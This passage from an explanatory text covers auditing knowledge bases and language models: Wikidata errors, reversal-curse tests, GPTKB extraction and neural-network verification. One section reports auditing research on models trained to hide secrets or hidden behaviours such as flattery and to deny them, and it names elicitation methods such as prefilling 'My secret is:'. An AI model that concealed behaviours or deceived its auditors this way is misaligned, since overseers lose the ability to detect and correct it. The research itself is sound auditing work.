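For SNOMED CT, computing justifications is therefore now easier than deciding which of the millions of conclusions need review, or comparing methods for finding them. *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* proposes a common way to classify errors. The paper's planned next steps include a collection with examples of every type of error, on which researchers could compare auditing methods.

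### Misplaced and missing facts in Wikidata

The symmetry constraint on spouses helps find missing facts, while Wikidata's disjointness statements can help find incorrect classifications. These statements list classes that can't share members, such as people and ships. *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* (Doğan and Patel-Schneider, 2024) checked them in August 2024, when Wikidata contained more than 113 million items. It found 7,027 pairs of disjoint classes, 51 of which had at least one class that fell under both members of the pair. Summed across pairs, the violations involved 86,042 classes and 9,951,333 individual items. A class or item that violates two pairs is counted twice, so these totals overstate how many separate classes and items are affected.

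One wrong statement can cause thousands of violations, because every subclass inherits it. The researchers therefore looked for the most general classes that violated each pair of disjoint classes. Wikidata classed "bow", for example, as both a gun and a draft weapon, and correcting "bow" would probably also correct its 26 subclasses. Focusing on these general classes reduced the task to 14,480 cases, few enough for a small group to examine by hand.

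Of these cases, 10,656 were subclasses of "gene". Wikidata treated "gene" as an abstract entity, but many of its subclasses were also concrete objects. Doğan and Patel-Schneider argue that genes are physical, and that removing the link to "abstract entity" would resolve all 10,656 cases. They had resolved a similar conflict over "biological sequence" the opposite way, keeping it as abstract data and removing the physical classification. Either choice restores consistency, but for "biological sequence" they followed another ontology, which they cited.

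Sometimes the constraint itself is false. Wikidata divided vehicles into land vehicles, watercraft, aircraft and spacecraft, with no overlap allowed, which left no correct place for a seaplane.

Zhao and Takeda (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, confirmed classification errors and over-general links in the domains they examined, and built a system that lets users inspect the classes above any item. *WiCleanData* (2026) proposes repairing violations of type constraints by correcting the class hierarchy, and describes refining Wikidata as still largely manual and time-consuming.

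Constraints reveal only some of the missing facts. A symmetry check, for example, can't detect a marriage that the clerk never entered. To estimate how many marriages are missing, the auditor needs an independent list, such as an archive of marriage certificates. If she looks up 100 randomly chosen certificates in the register and eight are missing, the register covers about 92% of the marriages in the archive. No such archive exists for common sense, which is why Davis considers Cyc's coverage much harder to measure than its accuracy.

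### Tracing sources and sampling for truth

The provenance of an entry is the record of who entered it, when, and from which document. A derived fact has no document of its own, so the auditor computes its justification and looks up the source of each statement in that justification. For (Ben, spouse, Ada), she needs to find the certificate that supports (Ada, spouse, Ben) and find out who declared "spouse" symmetric and on what grounds.

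Whether a triple has a source is a separate question from whether it obeys the axioms. *GraphMERT* (Belova, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) calls a triple factual if a source supports it and valid if it fits the ontology. If a marriage certificate listed Ada and a ship as spouses, the triple recording their marriage would be factual but invalid, whereas a plausible marriage that the clerk invented would be valid but not factual.

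A source can also be wrong or out of date, so the auditor should check a random sample of facts against the world. If 1% of the facts in a large knowledge base are false, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no false ones. A sample of 300 without errors is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

An auditor should sample entered and derived facts separately. Declaring "brother" symmetric produces false conclusions that a sample of entries would never include. A marriage derived by symmetry is true exactly when the entry it came from is true, so checking both directions adds little information.

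Error rates can also differ greatly between relations. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) audited Wikidata facts that it had used as test questions for language models. About 75% of the questions about company headquarters relied on out-of-date facts. For instance, Wikidata still placed Roku in Los Gatos, although the company had moved to San Jose in 2019. The questions covered mostly obscure facts and were not a random sample, so the figure can't be applied to Wikidata as a whole. The Roku error illustrates that a knowledge base can be consistent and still contain false statements, since no axiom prevents a company from having its headquarters in Los Gatos.

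### What a name adds to a symbol

The same audit found that Wikidata's "creator" relation often named the foundry that cast a sculpture instead of the sculptor. For Giacometti's *L'Homme qui marche I*, it listed the foundry Susse Frères. A reader who sees the word "creator" expects the artist, but the reasoner can use only the axioms and facts that contain the symbol.

In his 1976 essay "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", Drew McDermott warned AI researchers that calling a routine UNDERSTAND can mislead everyone, including the programmer, about what it does. He suggested calling it something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone was still convinced that it understood anything.

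If we rename the relation in the Olympias example R17, the two classes K1 and K2, and the two entities E1 and E2, the reasoner still derives the contradiction in the same way, because no step depends on R17 meaning marriage. The first two axioms make R17 a symmetric relation between people, which also describes "sibling" and "neighbour". Adding axioms that nobody has more than one R17 and that nobody is their own R17 would rule out those two meanings, but R17 could still mean "opponent in today's round of the chess tournament".

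Further axioms would rule out more readings, but they could never single out marriage. If a situation makes all the statements true, we can exchange the people one for one and adjust the relations to match, and every statement will still be true. So the statements alone can't even determine which woman "Ada" refers to. In 1990, Stevan Harnad called the general difficulty the symbol grounding problem and compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese.

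According to Doğan and Patel-Schneider, many Wikidata users decide what a class means almost solely from its label. For example, "food waste" can mean discarded food or the act of wasting it, and the class ended up under both "concrete object" and "abstract entity".

One reply is that provenance and use connect the symbols to the world. A clerk typed "Ada" while reading a certificate that a particular woman had signed, and the registry sends letters to her at the address in her entry. On this view, "Ada" refers to her because of these connections, even if many other people would also satisfy the axioms.

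This reply seems right about a working registry, but it implies that the meaning doesn't come from the axioms. If somebody copied the file to a computer that nobody used, the reasoner would derive the same facts from the copy, but nobody would use it to send letters to Ada. A provenance record is also only a string of symbols until someone uses it to find the certificate.

Editors may also use one symbol for two different relations. For example, some may enter the sculptor under "creator" and others the foundry, even though the label is the same. An auditor can look for this problem by giving several clerks the same difficult cases. For "spouse", these might include separated couples, civil partnerships and marriages that only one country recognises. If the clerks disagree about which cases belong, the relation needs a clearer definition before anyone can say what share of its facts is true.

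## Auditing what a language model knows

An auditor has to find out what a language model knows by asking it questions, and the answers depend on how she asks. A model may correctly complete a sentence about Ada's marriage, fail to answer a question about Ben's, and then answer the same question after some reasoning. The auditor has to decide which of these results counts before she reports whether the model knows who Ben's spouse is.

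### The questions to ask

For one marriage that the register confirms, a full set of tests could look like this:

| Test | Example | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Completion in context | The start of an article about Ada, cut off just before her husband's name | The model hasn't stored the fact |
| Forward question | Who is Ada's spouse? | It can't recall the fact without the article |
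| Reverse question | Who is Ben's spouse? | It can't recall the fact from Ben's end |
| Multiple choice | Is Ben's spouse Ada, Cleo, Dora or Eve? | It can't recognise the answer either |
| Reverse question with reasoning | The same question, with room to reason first | Extra computation doesn't help |
| One-way control | Whose parent is Carl? (The model answers "Ada".) | It reverses relations that run only one way |

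The auditor should put each question in at least two wordings and ask it several times, because chatbots choose their words partly at random.

An auditor who doesn't know a commercial model's training text can't be sure which questions reverse the order in which that text names two entities. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training text. A question is direct if it asks for the entity that the Wikipedia article names second, and reverse if it asks for the one named first. For example, the article on the band Oasis says that they played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, so "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" is a reverse question. Other training texts may name the club first, so a correct answer to a reverse question doesn't prove that the model overcame the reversal curse.

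The scoring matters too. A measure from 2023, which Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models*, gives a couple one point if the model names each partner when given the other, and no points otherwise:

score(Ada, Ben) = [Ben is among the top k answers for Ada] × [Ada is among the top k answers for Ben]

Each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false, and the average over all couples is the model's symmetry score. Suppose a model names the right husband for 80 of 100 wives, the right wife for 60 of the husbands, and both partners for 55 couples. Its score is 0.55, but a model that is right in both directions for 55 couples and in neither direction for the other 45 would get the same score. The auditor should therefore report the two directions separately, along with the share of correct forward answers for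 which the reverse answer is also correct, here 55 out of 80, or 69%.

### Stored facts and recalled facts

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions each. They collected eight answers to every question and used another language model to judge them. A question's grade is the share of correct answers among those that are clearly right or wrong. If five answers about Ben's spouse are "Ada", two are "Cleo" and one is too vague to judge, the grade is 5/7, or 0.71. A model passes the question if the grade is above 0.5.

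The researchers define two levels of knowledge:

- A model has *encoded* a fact if it passes at least one of two tests that supply the original article up to the point where the answer appears. In one it continues the text, and in the other it answers a question.
- A model *knows* a fact if it passes all four questions asked without the article, two direct and two reverse.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall 25% to 33% of them. Most of their errors were therefore on facts they could produce when given the article text leading up to the answer.

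Part of this gap comes from the definitions. Passing either of two tests is easier than passing all four, so a model could show a gap even if every question were equally hard. A model that answers each question correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, would count as knowing only about 81% of the facts (0.95⁴). Real failures aren't independent, so we can't use this calculation to work out how much of the gap is an artefact. But the model may have answered three of the four questions correctly about a fact that counts as "not known".

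Comparisons between similar questions avoid this problem. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when asked direct questions and 74% when asked reverse ones. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. The wording of the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests, which fits the finding that word order, rather than phrasing, hinders recall.

Encoding and recall also depend on how well known a fact is. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited. An auditor who tests only famous couples will therefore overestimate how well a model recalls marriages in general.

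In smaller models, missing facts are still the larger problem. The one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to encode 23%. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and later models may recall more. The study's facts come only from Wikipedia, which developers probably give extra weight in training, so models may have encoded a smaller share of the facts in other sources.

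WikiProfile doesn't test for false reversals. Each of its reverse questions has one correct answer, so a model that confused parents with children could still score well. An auditor has to add one-way controls to detect this kind of confusion.

### Recognising an answer without recalling it

Calderon and colleagues also asked the direct and reverse questions as multiple choice, with three wrong answers of the same type as the right one. In this format, nine models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Random guessing can't explain this, because a model that guesses among four options gets more than half of eight questions right only about 3% of the time.

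The researchers conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and merely fail to recall it in one. But their multiple-choice test can't distinguish this explanation from another, because it puts the right answer in the prompt. A model that has stored only "Ada's spouse is Ben" can recall the husband of each of the four women and choose the one whose husband is Ben. It would pass without a link from Ben to Ada. Gemini did something similar when it searched for the diver who swam with the Kraken, but it wrote out its steps, whereas a model taking the multiple-choice test would have to carry them out within its layers.

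Either way, a program that asks the model whether a proposed marriage is correct may work well, while one that asks for Ben's spouse fails on the same couple. The auditor should test in the format that the finished product will use, and report results from the other as additional information.

Letting the models reason before they answered greatly narrowed the gap between direct and reverse questions. GPT-5 gained 12 percentage points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which reduced its gap from 9 points to 2. In the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps models find what they have stored, though it may also help them work out an answer from related facts.

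Chaudhry and colleagues found that reasoning helped much less with strict reversals. Their invented facts appeared in training in only one order, whereas many texts may mention where Oasis first played, and some may name the club first. Well-known facts also have more connections that could lead to the answer. The auditor should therefore not expect GPT-5's improvement to carry over to a private register that appeared once in the model's fine-tuning data.

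### Extracting a knowledge base from a model

An auditor who tests one marriage at a time learns only about what she thinks to ask. She can instead have the model list what it knows, store the answers as triples, and search them like any other knowledge base. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in *GPTKB v1.5*.

Their program began with one entity, the engineer Vannevar Bush, and prompted the model for facts about him as triples. It then picked out the people, places and other named things in the answers and prompted the model about each of them. After ten rounds over 18 days, it had collected 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities, at a cost of $14,136.

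The model often used different names for the same relation. The program merged relations whose names were similar enough, which reduced their number from 936,000 to 381,000. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of the method, applied to the smaller GPT-4o-mini. In that version, the program compares the names' embeddings and merges rare relations more readily than common ones. It also looks for people whom the model has listed twice, treating two entries as the same person if they share a birth date, have similar names, and agree on 30% of their triples.

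To measure accuracy, the researchers took 1,000 random triples from GPTKB v1.5 and had another language model compare them with web search results. It classified 75.5% as true, 5% as plausible and 19.5% as false. People who checked 100 triples found 75% correct and 14% incorrect. GPT-4.1 scores about 90% on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, but that test is multiple choice and its designers selected the questions. The extracted triples instead cover whatever facts the model generated, many of them about obscure entities.

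### Marriages recorded from one side

*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) examined how often GPTKB v1.5 contains both directions of a symmetric relation. Most of the team that built GPTKB v1.5 also worked on the audit. Among the 20 most frequent symmetric relations, the sibling relation had the highest rate, with 23% of its triples present in both directions. The rate for spouses was 16%.

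These percentages are shares of triples rather than couples. Of every 100 spouse triples, 16 belong to eight couples recorded from both sides, and the other 84 each record a different couple from one side. That makes 92 couples, of whom 9% are recorded from both sides. The clerk's register, with one entry per marriage, would score zero on this measure, yet every question can be answered from it using the symmetry axiom. A low score therefore describes what the extraction produced, and the auditor still has to find out why the other direction is missing.

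| Why (Ben, spouse, Ada) may be missing | Where the fault lies | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The program never asked about Ben | Extraction | See whether Ben has any facts of his own |
| The model listed other facts about Ben and left out his marriage | Extraction | Ask specifically for his spouse |
| The triple is filed under another name for Ada or Ben | Merging | Search for their other names |
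| Ada isn't really married to Ben | The model's forward answer | Check the marriage against a reliable source |
| The model can't recall Ada when given Ben | The model's recall | Ask for Ben's spouse, then offer Ada as one of several options |

Several of these problems do occur. Ghosh and colleagues found at least 112,000 entities that GPTKB v1.5 also lists under a different name, and more than 4,000 family triples that mix up real people and fictional characters. For instance, the model named Eliza Hamilton as the wife of the title character in the musical *Hamilton*, but when the program then queried it about her, it described the historical person. In the first version of GPTKB, GPT-4o-mini gave an empty answer for about half of the 5.8 million entities.

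To test whether incomplete extraction caused the gap, Ghosh and colleagues took 100 spouse triples without a counterpart and asked GPT-4.1 for the missing direction. It gave the expected name in 9% of cases, gave no answer in 13%, and made up an answer in the rest. If the same rate held for all the one-sided couples, asking again would raise the number of complete couples from 8 to about 16 out of 92, so incomplete extraction explains only a small part of the gap.

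However, some of the 100 original triples were probably false, since only about 74% of the triples about people were true in the accuracy check. If Ada isn't married to Ben, the model shouldn't be expected to name her as his wife. Some people have also married more than once, so another name could be correct. Even if a quarter of the 100 triples were false and the model failed on all of those, it would have given the expected name for only 9 of the other 75. The model's recall in the missing direction is therefore poor, though it is hard to measure exactly.

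The follow-up doesn't support Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that the model can't judge whether a relation is symmetric. The model had to produce a particular name to answer correctly, and it could fail to do so while treating marriage as symmetric in every other respect. GPT-4.1 was also one of the 13 models in Calderon and colleagues' study, where reverse answers were no harder for it to recognise than direct ones. That result doesn't prove that the model understands symmetry, because it may have recalled the facts in the forward direction, and the questions covered many kinds of relation.

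A fairer test would put the fact in the prompt. The auditor could write "Ada's spouse is Ben", add a second couple, and ask who Ben's spouse is, then write "Ada is a parent of Carl" and ask whose parent Carl is. A model that answers "Ada" to the first question but doesn't answer "Ada" to the second can distinguish the two relations. If it still can't name Ben's spouse when the sentence is removed from the prompt, it can apply the rule but lacks the fact in that direction.

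Merging relation names can also create symmetry that was absent from the model's output. Suppose the model outputs two correct triples, (Apple, founder, Steve Jobs) and (Steve Jobs, founder of, Apple). If the program merges "founder of" into "founder", the knowledge base contains the relation in both directions and implies that Apple founded Steve Jobs. Ghosh and colleagues found such errors for "founder", "author" and "abbreviation". An auditor who counts false reversals in an extracted knowledge base should therefore check the relation names in the model's original output.

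### Tracing an extracted fact

GPTKB 2.0, which appeared in August 2026, makes this kind of check easier. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) built it from GPT-5.1 and used the smaller GPT-5 mini to determine which names refer to the same thing. It contains 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities. The extraction took 70 days and cost $6,992.

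The earlier version identified entities by their names, so two people called John Smith were merged into one entity. In the new version, each entity has an identification number and a short description, such as "A 2005 historical drama thriller film" for *Munich*. Whenever the model mentions a name, the program retrieves the most similar existing entries. GPT-5 mini then compares them with the triple in which the name occurred and determines whether the name refers to one of those entries or to a new entity. This happens during extraction, so the next question can specify which John Smith it is about.

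In samples the researchers checked by hand, 94.5% of the decisions to merge two mentions of an entity were correct, as were 97.5% of the decisions to keep them apart. For relations, the figures were 89% and 91%. So errors like the one with "founder" can still occur.

Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) describe the public website in *GPTKB 2.0*. A user can trace the chain of questions from the first entity, again Vannevar Bush, to any fact. She can also see the model's original wording, the existing entries that the program considered as possible matches, and the prompt it used to choose between them. If (Ben, spouse, Ada) is missing, she can check whether the program merged Ben with somebody else. The website also accepts queries in SPARQL, a standard query language, so she can count how many spouse triples have a counterpart without querying the model.

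This record shows where in the extraction a fact came from, but not what evidence supports it. The auditor can trace a marriage in the register to a certificate, but can trace a fact here only to an answer from GPT-5.1. Hu and colleagues list the lack of references as a limitation.

Human checkers rated 94.5% of a sample of 200 triples from GPT-5.1 true, and an automatic checker rated 92.8% of a sample of 1,000 true. The figure for GPTKB v1.5, which used GPT-4.1, was 75%. The improvement probably owes more to clearer records than to GPT-5.1 having more accurate knowledge. The automatic checker could now read each entity's description, which makes ambiguous triples easier to verify, and without the descriptions it rated only 80% of the triples true.

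### Knowledge that stays hidden

A model may also hold a fact that none of its answers contain. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) looked for such hidden knowledge in three open models with seven to nine billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions on four relations, including "spouse".

They measure knowledge by how well a model ranks possible answers. For each question, they form every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer and calculate

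K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability of generating the answer, or from a probe that reads the model's internal activations. The model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a clearly higher K than any score based on the output.

One question was which company made the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. It had two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which made eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. When the researchers ranked the answers by the model's probability of generating them, "BMW" came first, "Volvo" ranked above the other three wrong answers, and "Volvo Buses" came last, for a K of 3/8. The probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones, for a K of 1.

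Across the three models, K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best output-based score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. An auditor who relied on sampling would have concluded that the model didn't know these answers.

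This test supplies the answer, as a multiple-choice question does. The probe reads the activations after the model has processed both "Who is Ben's spouse?" and "Ada", so a high score could again come from a fact stored only in the direction from Ada to Ben. Calderon and colleagues suggest that such knowledge may be less hidden than it seems, because the right context, such as the beginning of the original article, might help the model recall it. Hidden knowledge has also been hard to use so far. When the researchers had the probe choose the best of the 1,000 answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%, because for many questions the correct answer was not among them.

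### Models trained to conceal something

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep secrets, so that they would know what each model was hiding. The models in Gekhman and colleagues' study had no such training. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained one model on personal questions with answers that all assumed the user was a woman, and another on answers that assumed a man. Both models learned to use this assumption while denying that they knew the user's gender. Other models kept a secret word, or followed a coded instruction that they refused to reveal. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret.

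The most effective methods used only text. One was to start the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:" and let it continue. Another was to have the model write the user's next message, since training had taught it to withhold the secret only in its own replies. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the user's gender and the coded instructions. They worked less well for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that word.

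The researchers also gave the auditor information from the model's activations. One technique converts the activations of a middle layer directly into words, as if that layer were the last. Another breaks them into features that people can label. Both usually improved the auditor's guesses, and the same information from a model without the secret generally didn't help, so the improvement came from the secret. But a model can refuse a direct question without drawing on its secret, and then the activations may contain no trace of it.

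Such tests can also make activations look more useful than they are. In an earlier version of the study, reading activations worked much better on the secret-word models, but much of the advantage disappeared after the researchers mixed unrelated conversations into the training data. The narrow training data had biased the activations towards the secret, which might not happen in a model that learned a secret during ordinary training.

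In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison. They built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country, and trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of the investigations. The best tool, which used a second language model to write many text beginnings for the investigated model to complete, raised this to 58%.

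Tools that read or changed the activations helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. With these models, the tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. One tool meant to make the models more honest reduced overall success to 22.3%.

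The results are relevant to any audit for concealed knowledge, even though they concern hidden behaviours rather than facts about marriages. Success depended heavily on how the model had acquired the behaviour and how thoroughly it had been trained to deny it. An auditor of a commercial model usually knows neither and has no access to the activations, so a search that finds nothing doesn't show that the model has no concealed knowledge.

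### Why asking the model about itself is not enough

Asking a model which marriages it knows would be much simpler, but the answer may not reflect the facts in its parameters, because the model produces it in the same way as any other text. The models that denied knowing the user's gender show that developers can train a model to give answers that contradict the information in its parameters.

There is also little evidence that models without such training can report on their own knowledge. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) compared 21 open models' answers to questions about sentences, such as whether they were grammatical, with the probabilities the models gave to those sentences. If a model could examine its own knowledge, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of another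 model with nearly the same knowledge. Song and colleagues found no evidence of this.

*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) points out that failing to find an ability doesn't prove it is absent. It also cites studies in which some models could recognise their own outputs, or learned to predict how they would answer a hypothetical question. Those abilities would still not give an auditor a list of what a model has stored.

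As a practical example, Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT how many people it knows, and it answered only that the number could be in the millions or billions. It also answered that it knows more men than women, which they count as false because GPTKB v1.5 describes 196,000 entities as female and 168,000 as male. These counts don't show whether the answer was right, because GPTKB v1.5 gives a gender for only about 22% of the people in it, and in GPTKB 2.0, extracted from a different model, men outnumber women by about two to one. However, ChatGPT had no such counts to base its answer on.

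Questions about one particular answer are more useful. Gekhman and colleagues showed their models a question with a proposed answer and measured the probability that the model would call it true. This score ranked the answers better than any other score based on a model's output, including the probability of generating the answer. Asking the models to state their confidence as a number worked poorly. An auditor can therefore ask whether Ada is Ben's spouse and use the probability of "true" as evidence about that marriage. She should first measure how often such judgements are right for couples from the register, and include some false couples to see whether the model accepts those too.

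## Proving that a rule holds in every case

A proof covers every case within a stated scope, including couples who haven't married yet, whereas an auditor's questions cover only the cases she tries. Such a proof is short for a symbolic reasoner, but for a neural network it is feasible only if the network is small or has a suitable form. Nobody can currently prove that a large language model follows a relational rule, so engineers enforce the rule with a separate program.

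### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose a network takes two people from the register and outputs whether the first is the spouse of the second. It is symmetric on a pair if it gives the same output in both orders. The 1,000 people form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. A tester draws 300 of them at random, runs the network in both orders on each, and finds that the two outputs match for every pair drawn.

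If a share p of all pairs fail, one random pair passes with probability 1 − p, and 300 independent draws all pass with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a network follows the rule for all 300 pairs in a random sample, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%, or roughly 3 divided by the sample size. With any higher failure rate, more than 95% of such samples would contain a failure. But if there are 499,500 pairs in total, a network that breaks the rule for almost 5,000 of them could still pass.

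The bound assumes that the tester draws pairs independently and with equal probability, that she recognises every failure, and that nobody changes the network afterwards. It also applies to the average failure rate over all pairs, only 300 of which are couples. A network that broke the rule for every couple and no one else would have a failure rate of 0.06%, and a sample of 300 pairs would contain no couples about five times out of six. A tester who cares about couples should therefore sample from the couples or test all 300.

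She could also test all 499,500 pairs, which takes 999,000 runs and is easy with a small network. That would prove symmetry for these 1,000 people, but not for anyone added to the register later. If the network's input describes each person as a list of real numbers, there are infinitely many possible inputs, and only a general argument can cover them all.

### Proofs about a reasoner

A reasoner is sound if it derives only statements that the knowledge base entails, and complete if it derives all of them. Both properties are easy to show for a Datalog engine that computes every consequence in advance.

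The engine is sound because each step applies a rule whose conclusion is true whenever its conditions are, so it can't derive a false statement from true ones. The proof of completeness uses a world in which the only true triples are those in the store when the engine stops. Every rule holds in that world, because otherwise the engine would have had another triple to add. The whole knowledge base is therefore true there, while any triple missing from the store is false, so the knowledge base doesn't entail the missing triple. The proof doesn't depend on the number of couples, so it also covers couples who register later.

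Plain Prolog is sound but not complete, because it can loop forever on the symmetry rule without finding Ben's spouse. Soundness and completeness don't depend on whether the axioms are true.

A complete reasoner may also take too long. The cost depends on what the language can express:

| Language | Can it declare "spouse" symmetric? | Time in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| OWL 2 EL | No | Polynomial |
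| OWL 2 QL and OWL 2 RL | Yes | Polynomial |
| ALC, a basic description logic | No | Exponential |
| OWL 2 DL | Yes | At least doubly exponential, as far as anyone knows |

Doubling the size of the knowledge base multiplies polynomial time by at most a fixed factor, whereas a single extra axiom can double exponential time. Franz Baader, Sebastian Brandt and Carsten Lutz showed in 2008 that adding symmetric relations to the logic behind OWL 2 EL raises the worst-case time from polynomial to exponential. OWL 2 QL and OWL 2 RL can include symmetric relations without this increase because they restrict other kinds of axiom. Worst cases are rare in practice, and reasoners for OWL 2 DL handle many real knowledge bases quickly.

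These proofs concern algorithms, but the software that implements them can still have bugs. In 2021, Muhammad Numair Mansur and colleagues tested three mature Datalog engines and found 13 previously unknown bugs that produced wrong answers. One protection is to prove the program itself correct with a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof. Véronique Benzaken and colleagues did this for a Datalog engine in 2017.

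Another approach is to have a fast, unverified engine output a certificate for each fact, which a small verified program then checks. Johannes Tantow and colleagues built such a checker for Datalog in 2025. The certificate for (Ben, spouse, Ada) is the entry (Ada, spouse, Ben) and the symmetry rule. The checker confirms that both are in the knowledge base and that applying the rule to the entry yields the fact. It rejects false derivations, but a faulty engine could still miss facts. To detect missing facts, a checker has to confirm that no rule adds anything to the final store, which for the register means looking up the reverse of each of the 600 triples.

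### Turning a network into constraints

To prove a property of a neural network, a program can search for an input that violates it. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) describe the usual method. The program translates the network and the negation of the property into one set of constraints and passes them to a solver. Any solution gives an input that violates the property, and if no solution exists, the property holds for every input.

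Most layers translate into linear equations. Units such as the ReLU are harder to handle. A ReLU outputs z when z ≥ 0 and 0 when z < 0. Once the solver has picked one of these two cases for every ReLU, the remaining problem is linear and easy to solve, but k ReLUs have 2ᵏ combinations of cases.

Take a toy network in which each person is a number between 0 and 1 and the score is

s(x, y) = max(0, x − y) + 0.999 · max(0, y − x)

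The network answers "spouses" if the score is at least 0.5, so it breaks symmetry if s(x, y) ≥ 0.5 while s(y, x) < 0.5. If x is larger than y by d, then s(x, y) = d and s(y, x) = 0.999d. The solver therefore looks for a d that satisfies both d ≥ 0.5 and 0.999d < 0.5. One solution is d = 0.5002, for example with x = 0.9 and y = 0.3998. Only about 0.05% of random pairs violate the rule, so a random sample of 300 pairs would miss the fault 86% of the time. If an engineer changes 0.999 to 1, the two scores are always equal and the constraints have no solution, which proves symmetry for all of the infinitely many pairs.

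The solver had to consider two runs of the network at once, because no single output can violate symmetry. An engineer joins two identical copies of the network, gives one (x, y) and the other (y, x), and uses the solver to check whether their classifications can differ. Using two copies doubles the number of units and so squares the number of combinations. Xie and colleagues discuss a similar property, fairness, which requires the same output for any two inputs that differ only in a sensitive feature such as sex.

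A faster approach, abstract interpretation, computes ranges instead of exact values. It never proves a false property, but it can fail to prove a true one. In the corrected toy network, x and y lie between 0 and 1, so each maximum does too, and each score lies between 0 and 2. These ranges allow one score to be 0.6 and the other 0.4, so the method fails to prove the symmetry, even though it holds. To prove it, the method would have to track how the two runs are related.

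Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking such properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known method can always find one, or rule one out, in polynomial time. The problem is this hard because ReLU units can act as on-off switches, so a network can encode any logical puzzle about true and false statements. A method that was fast for all networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

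Katz and colleagues verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 ReLU units each. Later tools have verified image classifiers with millions of parameters, usually for the narrower property that small changes to one image don't change its label. Large language models have billions of parameters. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) consider this kind of verification fundamentally unsuitable for such models because it doesn't scale, loses too much precision, and needs parameters that companies keep private.

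### Letting one network define the terms

A property has to be stated formally before it can be proved. It is easy to write a formula requiring the same verdict in both orders, but harder to write one that defines a genuine marriage certificate when the input is a scanned image. Xie and colleagues define such terms with a second network, called a specification network. In their example, the first network controls a car and the specification network recognises stop signs. The property is that the first network outputs "decelerate" whenever the specification network detects a stop sign. Their prototype passes both networks to an existing solver, and they tested it on networks for traffic signs and handwritten digits.

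For the register, network g could check whether a scan is a marriage certificate, and network f could read it. The property would be that if g accepts a scan, f finds the same couple when the two names swap places. Solvers often return counterexamples unlike any real input, such as an image of random dots, and a specification network such as g can exclude these.

The proof then depends on g. If g rejects certificates in old handwriting, the proof doesn't cover them, and f may fail on exactly those. If f and g learned from the same scans, they may fail on the same certificates. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training the specification network on different data and, preferably, with a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators could supply such networks. Someone still has to test g on real certificates, so the proof only moves part of the testing from f to g.

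Another approach applies ordinary axioms to several networks at once. Papi's *Integrating and Reasoning with Data-Induced Information* combines an ontology with one classifier for each class and relation. A relation's classifier takes descriptions of two entities and outputs 1 or 0. The classifiers' outputs can contradict the axioms. For example, one may classify two patients as compatible blood donors while another classifies their blood types as incompatible. The system then discards as few descriptions as possible to restore consistency.

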